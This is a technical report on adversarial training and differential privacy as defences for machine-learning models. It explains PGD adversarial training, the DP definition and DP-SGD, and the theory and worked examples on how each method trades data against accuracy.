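# Adversarial training and differential privacy as robustness measures: their costs in data and accuracy

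## What each method protects against and how it works

Adversarial training and differential privacy both modify the usual way of training a machine-learning model. Normally, an algorithm runs the model on labelled examples and adjusts the model's many numbers (its parameters) so that its predictions fit the labels better. Adversarial training replaces each example with a version that an attack procedure has altered to fool the model, so that the finished model makes fewer mistakes on altered inputs. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model, mostly by adding random noise during training.

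Guides to AI security tend to recommend adversarial training and differential privacy (DP) together, as *Security‑First AI* (2025) does, usually with a warning that adversarial training needs more data and DP reduces accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million computer-generated pictures to make one image classifier robust on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with only 50,000 training images. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how the noise in private training makes it harder for a language model to learn. But adversarial training can also reduce accuracy, and DP can also require more data. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), adversarial training often worsens performance on normal inputs. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) hold that a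 private model can often come close to a non-private one if the training set and the computing budget are large enough. There are therefore four claims to test, since each method may need more data and each may reduce accuracy.

### Three attackers

A model's robustness depends on the attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers by the stage at which they act and what they control.

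An evasion attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have, for instance, made a classifier misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

A poisoning attacker acts earlier, by inserting or changing training records. Spam filters were among the first targets. The attacker may want to ruin the model generally, make it fail on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers a mistake whenever the attacker later adds it to an input.

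A privacy attacker queries the model to learn about the people or documents in its training data, rather than to cause errors. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in that data. If the data came from cancer patients, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Adversarial training defends against evasion attacks, and differential privacy (DP) defends against privacy attacks. Because DP limits how much any one record can affect the model, it also gives some protection against poisoning, but this guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

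Making a model more robust does not necessarily make it more private. Adversarial training can increase the influence of individual records (*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, 2025), and privacy attackers exploit that influence. *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) nevertheless classifies adversarial training as a form of private training, on the grounds that a more robust model is less prone to privacy breaches. Privacy defences also failed to provide robustness in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which tested image classifiers with built-in privacy defences (none of them DP) against a standard set of evasion attacks. At the usual perturbation radius, every classifier had 0% accuracy under attack. At smaller radii, where accuracy differed, the classifiers that leaked less were easier to fool.

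### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average error smallest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ρ of L(θ, x + v, y) ]

Here x is an input, say an image, and y is its correct label. The vector v is the alteration, with one entry for each pixel value. The norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest entry of v in absolute value, so the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ρ, the perturbation radius. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from y. θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for the average over all the inputs the model might meet, which in practice means the average over the training examples. For any θ, the attacker picks the v that causes the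 largest loss on each input, and training adjusts θ to make the average of these losses as small as possible.

For a deep network, nobody can find the inner maximum exactly with a reasonable amount of computation, because the loss has many peaks within the allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate it. On CIFAR-10, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set ρ to 8 and used seven PGD moves of size 2. One training step runs as follows.

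1. Draw a batch of images and shift each one to a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value this shows whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the harmful direction, however steep or shallow the slope.
4. Project: wherever a value has drifted more than 8 from the original, put it back at the limit.
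5. Repeat from the second step until the attack has made its seven moves.
6. Give the altered image its correct label and do with it what ordinary training does with a clean one: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a little way downhill.

The projection keeps a pixel value that starts at 120 between 112 and 128. Without it, seven steps of 2 could move the value by 14.

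The last step needs justification because the most damaging v changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies it for smooth losses and exact maxima, because the gradient at the altered image then gives a direction that improves the whole min-max objective. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments, in which the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

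The protection depends a good deal on the strength of the attack used in training. When the same researchers trained against a single large step instead of several small ones, the network overfitted to the narrow set of alterations that attack produces and was still vulnerable to PGD. Strong attacks require more computation because each step takes a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson's group, using ten steps per image, estimated that a training iteration took nine times as much computation as a regular one.

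### The definition of differential privacy

DP starts from a comparison between two training sets, d and d′, that are identical except that one contains a single record the other lacks. Let M be the training procedure, randomness included, and S any set of possible outcomes, for example all the trained models that would give a certain answer to a certain question. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the now standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

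Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with d and d′ exchanged. To satisfy it, the procedure must be random. If a deterministic procedure gave different models for d and d′, some outcome would have probability 1 for d and 0 for d′, which violates the inequality for every finite ε.

The number δ is a small allowance for failure. A procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the inequality, and if δ were one over the number of records, it would publish one record on average. Practitioners therefore set δ below one over the number of records.

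The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on ε. At ε = 1 the factor exp(ε) is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance when a person's record is absent can have at most about a 2.7% chance when the record is present. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so a 0.01% chance can rise to up to about 30%.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) restates the definition as a limit on the error rates of an attacker guessing whether a record was in the data, which makes ε = 1 and ε = 8 easier to compare. If δ is negligible and the attacker wrongly flags 1% of absent records, then at ε = 1 the attacker can detect at most 2.7% of the records that are present, hardly better than chance. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the definition alone guarantees almost no protection against this attacker. An attacker limited to one false alarm per ten thousand absent records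 still cannot detect more than 30% at ε = 8.

These are upper limits, and they assume an attacker who knows every other record in the training set and has only one yes-or-no question left to answer. Most real attackers know far less. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which training at ε = 320, where the formal guarantee is nearly worthless, still made attempts to extract training text from a language model fifteen times less successful. They also cite attacks that came close to the limit when the attacker knew as much as the definition assumes. They advise treating ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable for many applications, but acknowledge that the second figure is based more on common usage than on any derivation. They also insist on stating what counts as a record, because someone who contributed two hundred messages has much less protection than ε suggests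 if the guarantee covers single messages.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the usual training method, which adjusts the model's parameters one batch of data at a time to reduce its error. Abadi and colleagues describe DP-SGD as follows.

1. Sampling. Pick each of the N training examples independently with probability L/N, which gives a batch of about L.
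2. Per-example gradients. For each example in the batch, compute separately the direction in which that example alone would move the parameters. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clipping. Fix a threshold C. If an example's gradient is longer than C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 comes down to 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
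4. Summing and noise. Add up the clipped gradients, then add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. Divide by L.
5. Update. Move the parameters against the noisy average, as in ordinary training.
6. Accounting. Record how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

Clipping makes a privacy proof possible. Without it, a single odd example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C. Clipping and noise both distort the update, and a smaller ε requires more noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes the resulting predictions as "often drastically degraded" and puts the running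 time of a pass through the data at 10 to 30 times the usual. The slowdown depends heavily on software. Ponomareva's survey reports slowdowns of only about 1.5 times with tools that handle per-example gradients efficiently.

Training uses the same records repeatedly and leaks a little information about them each time, so a privacy guarantee requires a proven upper bound on the total leakage, reported as ε. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps. The best general theorem then available gives ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method, which uses the known shape of the noise, gives ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run. A reported ε can therefore overstate the leakage if the proof is loose, and part of what early work appeared to sacrifice for privacy was due to loose proofs.

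### What each method bounds

Adversarial training tries to limit the worst-case effect of changing a test input by at most ρ, with the training data unchanged. DP limits the worst-case effect of adding or removing one training record, however strange the record, but it does not limit the effect of an altered test input on the finished model.

DP comes with a proven guarantee that holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and any amount of outside knowledge, even one who controls all the other training records. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so nobody has to attack the finished model to establish it. But the proof covers only the procedure as written. Ponomareva and colleagues list common practices that break the guarantee, including layers that mix information across a batch and repeated tuning on the private data without counting it against the privacy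 budget. Even when the proof applies, the bound can be weak, as it is at ε = 8.

Adversarial training has no such proof. Mądry and colleagues speak of a guarantee, and the min-max objective would provide one if the loss were small at the true inner maximum. But training only reduces the loss at the alterations PGD finds on the training images. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum. They grant that an isolated higher maximum could still exist. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly classes the method as an empirical defence, in contrast to provable defences such as formal verification or randomized smoothing (which adds noise at prediction time), which often require too much computation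 to be practical. The distinction matters because evasion defences have a poor history. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that circumvented ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that broke thirteen published defences. Adversarial training is among the few approaches that have held up, which is a good reason to use it, though a stronger attack could still lower its score.

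### Accuracy, sample size and the letter ε

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. When people say differential privacy reduces accuracy, they mean that a model trained with it has lower clean accuracy than the same kind of model trained without it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within radius ρ. The figure therefore depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, with the same parameters and radius. The measured figure can only overstate the true one, because an untried attack might cause more errors. Researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, so that figures from different papers are overstated in the same way.

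Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. It depends on whether that error is measured on clean inputs, on attacked inputs, or on clean inputs for a model that must also meet a given privacy budget. A harder learning problem means lower accuracy from the same training set, or more examples to reach the same accuracy. More data can therefore make up for lost accuracy, except where the best achievable accuracy has fallen.

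Papers on adversarial examples usually write ε for the perturbation radius, while papers on privacy write ε for the privacy budget. In Mądry's paper, ε = 8 means a change of up to eight brightness levels out of 255, but in a DP paper it means that two probabilities can differ by a factor of nearly three thousand. Raising ε makes the standard of protection stricter when ε is a radius and laxer when it is a budget. A paper on privacy defences can also use ε for the radius, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* does in its robustness tests, where ε = 0.031, or 8/255. From here on, this report uses ρ for the radius and ε only for the privacy budget.

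## Theory: does resisting altered inputs require more data?

Theory and experiments both support the warning that adversarial training needs more data. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness in *It Is All About Data*. Their main finding was that a model needs more samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. In 2026, however, two papers proved that robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Both conclusions can be true because the older theorems give the number of samples that one particular kind of data requires, while the newer ones give a number that is enough for any data.

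### The Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a classification problem simple enough to work out by hand. Each input x is a list of d numbers with a class y, which is either +1 or −1. The input equals yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where θ is a hidden list of d numbers. The two classes are therefore centred on θ and −θ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled inputs.

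The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and σ can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). One coordinate is therefore only weak evidence of the class, but an input has d coordinates, and together they are strong evidence. The averaging classifier multiplies each training input by its label, which gives a noisy copy of θ, and averages these copies to get w. For a new input x, it predicts the class from the sign of the score w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one training input is enough, with high probability, for 99% clean accuracy.

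Now suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ρ. If ρ is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one sample is still enough. For larger ρ, up to 1/4, the averaging classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy with on the order of ρ²√d samples. With fewer than about ρ²√d / log d samples, any algorithm's expected robust accuracy is at best about one half, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves. At a fixed ρ, inputs with a hundred times as many coordinates need roughly ten times as many samples for robust classification, but still only one for ordinary classification.

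### A worked example

Let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and set σ = 5 and ρ = 0.5. (This radius is larger than the theorem for the averaging classifier covers, but the normal distribution gives the accuracies directly.)

With a single training sample, each entry of w is the true ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. A new input of class +1 has an average score of about 10,000, because each coordinate contributes 1 on average. The standard deviation of the score is σ times the length of w, or 5 × 510 = 2,550. The average score is nearly four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time.

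The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by ρ = 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, which depends only on the sign of the matching entry of w. This reduces the score by ρ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. A linear classifier therefore withstands the attack exactly when y(w·x) is greater than ρ‖w‖₁. With one sample, the entries of w have an average absolute value of about 4.07, so the attacker can subtract about 20,300 from a score of about 10,000.

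| Training samples | Average score | Attacker can subtract | Standard deviation of score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,550 | 99.99% | about 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 1,350 | about 100% | 29% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 7,800 | 970 | about 100% | 99% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 710 | about 100% | about 100% |

Noise in w does little harm to clean accuracy because it raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so most of it cancels over 10,000 coordinates. An attacker prevents this cancellation by choosing the direction of each change according to the sign of the corresponding entry of w. Each entry then lowers the score in proportion to its size, whether it reflects the template or only noise. More samples help by shrinking the noise. With unlimited data, w would equal θ and the attacker could subtract only 5,000 from the score.

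### Why a better algorithm does not help

Averaging is a crude method, but Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound shows that, for large d, no cleverer method could succeed with the same single sample either.

Suppose each entry of θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n samples, everything a learner can know about θ is described by another normal distribution, centred on an estimate z, which is the sample average shrunk somewhat towards zero. Given this knowledge, new inputs of class +1 are normally distributed around z and new inputs of class −1 around −z, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts z from every input of class +1 and adds z to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so the altered input carries no information about its class and any classifier is right half the time.

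The attacker may do this only if no entry of z is larger than ρ in absolute value. A typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small while n is much smaller than σ². The largest of d such entries exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(2 log d), which produces the logarithm in the bound. The attack stays within the radius until n reaches roughly ρ²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the stated number of samples. The attacker needs only the training data to compute z, and the same alteration works against every algorithm trained on that data.

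The bound is weak for small problems. At d = 10,000, with the values from the example, the formula gives a minimum error of almost zero after one sample, so the table above shows only that averaging fails. At d = 100,000, with σ raised to 8.9 in proportion to d^(1/4), the formula implies that every algorithm has a robust error of at least about 23% after one sample, although clean accuracy from that sample would be about 99.99%.

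### Binary data and real images

The gap depends on the form of the data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1 and matches the class template with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is on the order of d^(−1/4). Ordinary classification again needs one sample. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at radii comparable to τ, and no linear classifier is robust beyond a radius of 3τ.

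But a classifier can avoid this difficulty by first rounding every coordinate to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. An attacker with a radius below 1 can turn a +1 into 0.3, say, but rounding turns it back into +1. Rounding therefore recovers the original input, and one sample is enough for 99% robust accuracy. This would not help in the Gaussian model, where coordinates can take any value, with no gaps between legitimate ones.

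Schmidt and colleagues tested both predictions on images. They trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits, mostly pure black and white), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). For each subset size, they recorded the best accuracy across several training radii and, in some cases, several network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under a PGD attack took considerably more training images than reaching it without one. On SVHN, the only dataset big enough for the accuracy curves to level off, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

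For MNIST they also replaced the network's first layer with fixed thresholding filters. This sharply reduced the number of images needed for robustness, and at a radius of 0.1 the thresholding alone gave nearly the best robustness then known. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are spread over the whole range.

The experiments fit the theory, but they measure how much data adversarial training needed, which may be more than the problem requires. The MNIST result suggests that it is, because the original network could have learned the same thresholding filters by itself. The smaller subsets therefore already contained enough information for a robust classifier, but training had not used it. On CIFAR-10 the network learned to withstand attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of its test images, with clean test accuracy of about 87%.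 Either a shortage of images or a poor training method could cause this failure to generalise. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most templates, and that an algorithm with good prior information about real images might need far fewer samples.

### Worst-case theory and the failure of robust ERM

Another branch of learning theory looks for guarantees that hold for every distribution of data. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner has a fixed class H of candidate classifiers, such as all linear ones. With high probability, it must find a classifier whose error is within α of that of the best classifier in H. The number of samples this takes depends on the VC dimension of H, V, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can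 divide some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, V = d.

If some classifier in H makes no errors, ordinary learning takes on the order of V/α samples, plus a term for the desired confidence. Without such a classifier, it takes on the order of V/α². The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training data. Robust ERM chooses the classifier with the fewest errors when each training example is altered in the worst allowed way for that classifier. Robust ERM is an idealised form of adversarial training, in which the attack always finds the worst alteration and the optimiser always finds the best parameters.

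*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that robust ERM can fail even when V = 1. The construction uses 3m points whose neighbourhoods of radius ρ do not overlap. The correct label is +1 at all these points and throughout their neighbourhoods. Each classifier in H labels almost every input +1, but for m of the 3m points, it labels one altered input near each point −1. No two classifiers share any of these mislabelled inputs. V is only 1 because no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

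Suppose the data come from only 2m of the points, and one classifier in H has no weak spots near any of them. After m samples, the learner has seen at most m of these points. Many classifiers in H have no weak spots near the seen points, and robust ERM has no basis for choosing the right one. A wrong choice has all its weak spots near unseen points, many of which will come up in testing. Montasser and colleagues prove that the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The same holds for any other proper learner, meaning one that must output a classifier in H. By combining such constructions for every m, they obtain a single class for which no number of samples is enough.

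Yet the problem is trivial for an improper learner, which may choose a classifier outside H, because it can always answer +1. It can also reach this answer by taking the majority vote of any three classifiers in H, since no input is a weak spot for more than one of them. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension and every set of allowed alterations. However, the number of samples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with V, which left open whether robustness requires much more data.

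### Binomial bagging

Two papers settled this question in 2026. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that when some classifier in H is perfectly robust, on the order of V/α samples are enough, the same as for ordinary learning. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same bound. That paper also matched the ordinary rate, V/α², for the case where no classifier in H is perfectly robust. Montasser's bound for that case has an extra logarithmic factor. The bounds hold whatever alterations the attacker makes.

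Both proofs rely on bagging, an old technique in which many models, each trained on a random part of the data, vote on the answer. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version called binomial bagging.

1. Take every possible subset of the m training examples. There are 2^m of them, including the empty one.
2. Run robust ERM on each subset.
3. For a new input, let all 2^m classifiers vote and return the majority answer.

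This is the same as tossing a coin for each training example to decide whether to keep it, then averaging over all outcomes.

To bound the error, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one training example, apply binomial bagging to the rest, and check whether any allowed alteration of the removed example fools the vote. They repeat this for each of the m training examples and prove that the vote can be fooled on at most 60V of them, however large m is. Since a new example comes from the same source as the training examples, the chance that an attacker can fool the vote on it is at most about 60V/m. For V = 1 and 6,000 training examples, that is 1%.

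The proof of q ≤ 60V assumes that H contains a classifier with no robust errors on the data. For each of the q failures, we choose one alteration that fooled the vote. At least half of the classifiers trained without that example must be wrong on the altered input, and these wrong classifiers make up at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers. The average classifier is therefore wrong on at least a quarter of the q altered inputs, which implies that at least one sixteenth of all the classifiers are wrong on at least q/5 of them.

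A classifier trained by robust ERM never misclassifies an altered version of an example in its training subset. If it is wrong on a particular group of q/5 altered inputs, its subset must have left out all the matching examples. When a coin toss decides whether to include each example, this happens with probability 2^(−q/5).

The last step counts the possible groups. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, when q is at least V. (Here e is the number 2.718.) One sixteenth of the classifiers have to fit into this many patterns, each of which accounts for at most a share 2^(−q/5), so

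2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. For V = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,609, so the inequality already fails.

This argument does not depend on the variety of possible attacks. A single classifier fails if any one of perhaps infinitely many alterations fools it, and in the 2019 construction each classifier has its own weak spots. To defeat a vote, the attacker must fool half the classifiers with the same alteration, and a class of low VC dimension offers few opportunities to do so.

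Exact binomial bagging is impractical. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would require 2^50,000 training runs, a number with about 15,000 digits. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote, and the number of runs then depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. For linear classifiers it equals V, but for some classes it is as high as 2^(V+1) − 1. Montasser proved that this dependence is unavoidable in general. For some classes, a learner limited to fewer runs of robust ERM than the dual VC dimension can fail even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation even when done once, so a method that needs thousands of runs, or exponentially many, saves data but requires an enormous amount of computation.

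The proof also requires each model to make no errors on the examples in its own subset, even when they are altered. Real adversarial training does not guarantee this, because PGD can miss a damaging alteration of a training image. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among ordinary adversarially trained networks would generalise better or reduce robust overfitting (the fall in robust test accuracy as adversarial training continues).

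### How both results can hold

The 2026 bound is consistent with the Gaussian model in the worked example. Linear classifiers on 10,000 coordinates have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the bound for 1% robust error is a constant times 10,000/0.01, or one million, samples. The averaging classifier needed far fewer, about nine for robust accuracy and one for clean accuracy.

Robust and ordinary learning need the same order of samples on the hardest distributions, where a learner needs on the order of V/α samples even without an attacker, and an attacker can increase that number only by a constant factor. On an easy distribution, ordinary learning needs far fewer samples, so an attacker could raise the number much more. In the Gaussian model, for example, it rises from 1 to about √d. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues asked whether on the order of d samples still suffice for linear classifiers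 when an attacker alters the test inputs. The 2026 theorems imply that they do, which is consistent with the 2018 result.

The Gaussian result is probably the better guide to image classifiers. Modern networks have far more parameters than training images, and similarly large VC dimensions, so a bound like 60V/m exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning also guarantees nothing, yet ordinary networks do well on clean test images. Real images must therefore be much easier than the worst case, and on easy data robustness can require extra samples. Hanneke and Shaeiri find their theorem striking because Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robustness requires more data for specific distributions, and because adversarially trained networks generalise so poorly in experiments.

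Before the 2026 theorems, low robust accuracy could have reflected a large, general data penalty that no learner could avoid. The theorems show that any such penalty comes from the particular distribution, the limits of computation, or the training method. If the training method is the cause, more data may not help, since robust ERM can fail at any sample size on a problem that a vote of three classifiers solves.

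### Robustness and clean accuracy with unlimited data

All these theorems compare the learner with the best robust classifier available, but they do not guarantee that this classifier is accurate on unaltered inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into the ordinary error on unaltered inputs and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ρ of its decision boundary. Lowering the second part may raise the first, and the question is whether this conflict would persist with unlimited data.

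*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which robustness conflicts with accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

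An attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature so that its mean is −0.03y. The average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features follow the pattern of class −1. Without an attacker, such an input belongs to class −1, and 5% of that class looks like this. Under attack, 95% of class +1 looks the same. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases, so each percentage point of clean accuracy it gives up can add at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 points of robust accuracy. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%. This limit comes from the distribution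 itself, so more samples cannot change it.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not have this structure. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. In SVHN the smallest distance is 0.094, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images. If two classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

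Their theorem is sound, but the measurement is weak evidence that it applies. Tsipras's distribution would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both robust and accurate on it. Among 50,000 draws with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, because random points in so many dimensions lie far apart. That difference is over sixty times the attack radius. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite dataset do not prove that the underlying classes are separated.

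In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation, that limited data can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists. They demonstrate this in linear regression without noise, with a learner that picks the smallest parameters consistent with its data. Suppose the first two true parameters are 1 and 0, and the training data so far carry no information about either, so the learner sets both to 0. Adding a correctly labelled point that shows they sum to 1 makes the learner set both to 0.5, which improves the first estimate but worsens the second. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough data to determine every parameter would remove the error. They also prove that, in this setting, unlabelled data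 can remove the tradeoff if the robust model is trained to match an ordinary model's predictions on them.

They give a further reason to doubt that the conflict is permanent for images. Researchers usually choose alterations too small for people to notice, so people already classify the altered images as accurately as the originals. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this argument. They replied that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models also use faint patterns that people ignore, and that a robust model would have to give those patterns up. If they are right, the permanent loss would be limited to the accuracy that depends on such patterns, and any further loss would come from limited data or the training method.

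## Theory: why privacy costs accuracy, and how data buys it back

DP-SGD makes a model less accurate because clipping distorts the average gradient and noise makes it less precise. A larger dataset reduces the harm from both, so for most problems a developer using DP can either accept lower accuracy or use more data.

### Clipping and noise

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which training should set to the average of some numbers. If 90% of the numbers are 0 and 10% are 10, the average is 1. With the loss ½(θ − x)², the gradient for a number x is θ − x. At θ = 1, each zero has a gradient of 1 and each ten has a gradient of −9. The zeros outnumber the tens nine to one, so the gradients cancel and training settles at θ = 1.

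Clipping every gradient at C = 1 limits each ten's pull to 1, which moves the balance to θ = 0.11. The tens lose most of their influence because these rare examples are the ones with large gradients. The resulting error is a bias that stays the same however many numbers the dataset contains, and it would remain even if DP-SGD added no noise.

Raising the threshold C to 9 would remove the bias but make the noise nine times as large, because the noise is proportional to C. In a batch of about L examples, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/L. A larger dataset allows larger batches at the same privacy budget, which reduces the noise. The developer can keep the lower noise or trade it for a higher C, which reduces the bias.

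### The cost of a private average

Each step of DP-SGD estimates an average of vectors, and a single such estimate is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose n random vectors, each with d coordinates and length at most 1, are used to estimate the mean of the distribution they come from. Without privacy, their average is typically off by about 1/√n, regardless of d.

A private estimate needs added noise. The Gaussian mechanism, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe it, adds to every coordinate a normal random number with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε. Here Δ is the furthest that one record can move the answer. Replacing a vector of length 1 with its opposite moves the average by 2/n, so Δ = 2/n. (This calculation treats n as public and protects against the replacement of a record.) Noise with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates has a total length of about s√d, which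 gives

privacy error ≈ 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · √d / (nε)

One record's influence does not grow with d, but the noise must cover every direction in which that record might point.

Let d = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The square root of the logarithm term is then 4.84, and the privacy error is about 969/n. With 10,000 records it is 0.097, nearly ten times the sampling error of 0.01. The two errors are independent, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Reaching a total error of 0.01 takes about 102,000 records, just over ten times as many as it would without privacy. The two errors are equal at about 939,000 records, where each is about 0.001.

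| Target error | Records without privacy | Records at ε = 1 | Records at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 9,700 | 97,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 102,000 | 974,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,590,000 | 10,200,000 |

At ε = 1, privacy multiplies the data requirement by 97 in the top row but by only 1.6 in the bottom row. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, while privacy error shrinks as 1/n. Cutting sampling error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much data, while cutting privacy error tenfold takes only 10 times as much.

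These figures are approximate. With a million records, a careful practitioner would choose a smaller δ, and δ = 10⁻⁷ would raise the noise by 18%. But the formula also adds more noise than necessary. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an exact calculation gives about 3.73 instead of 4.84.

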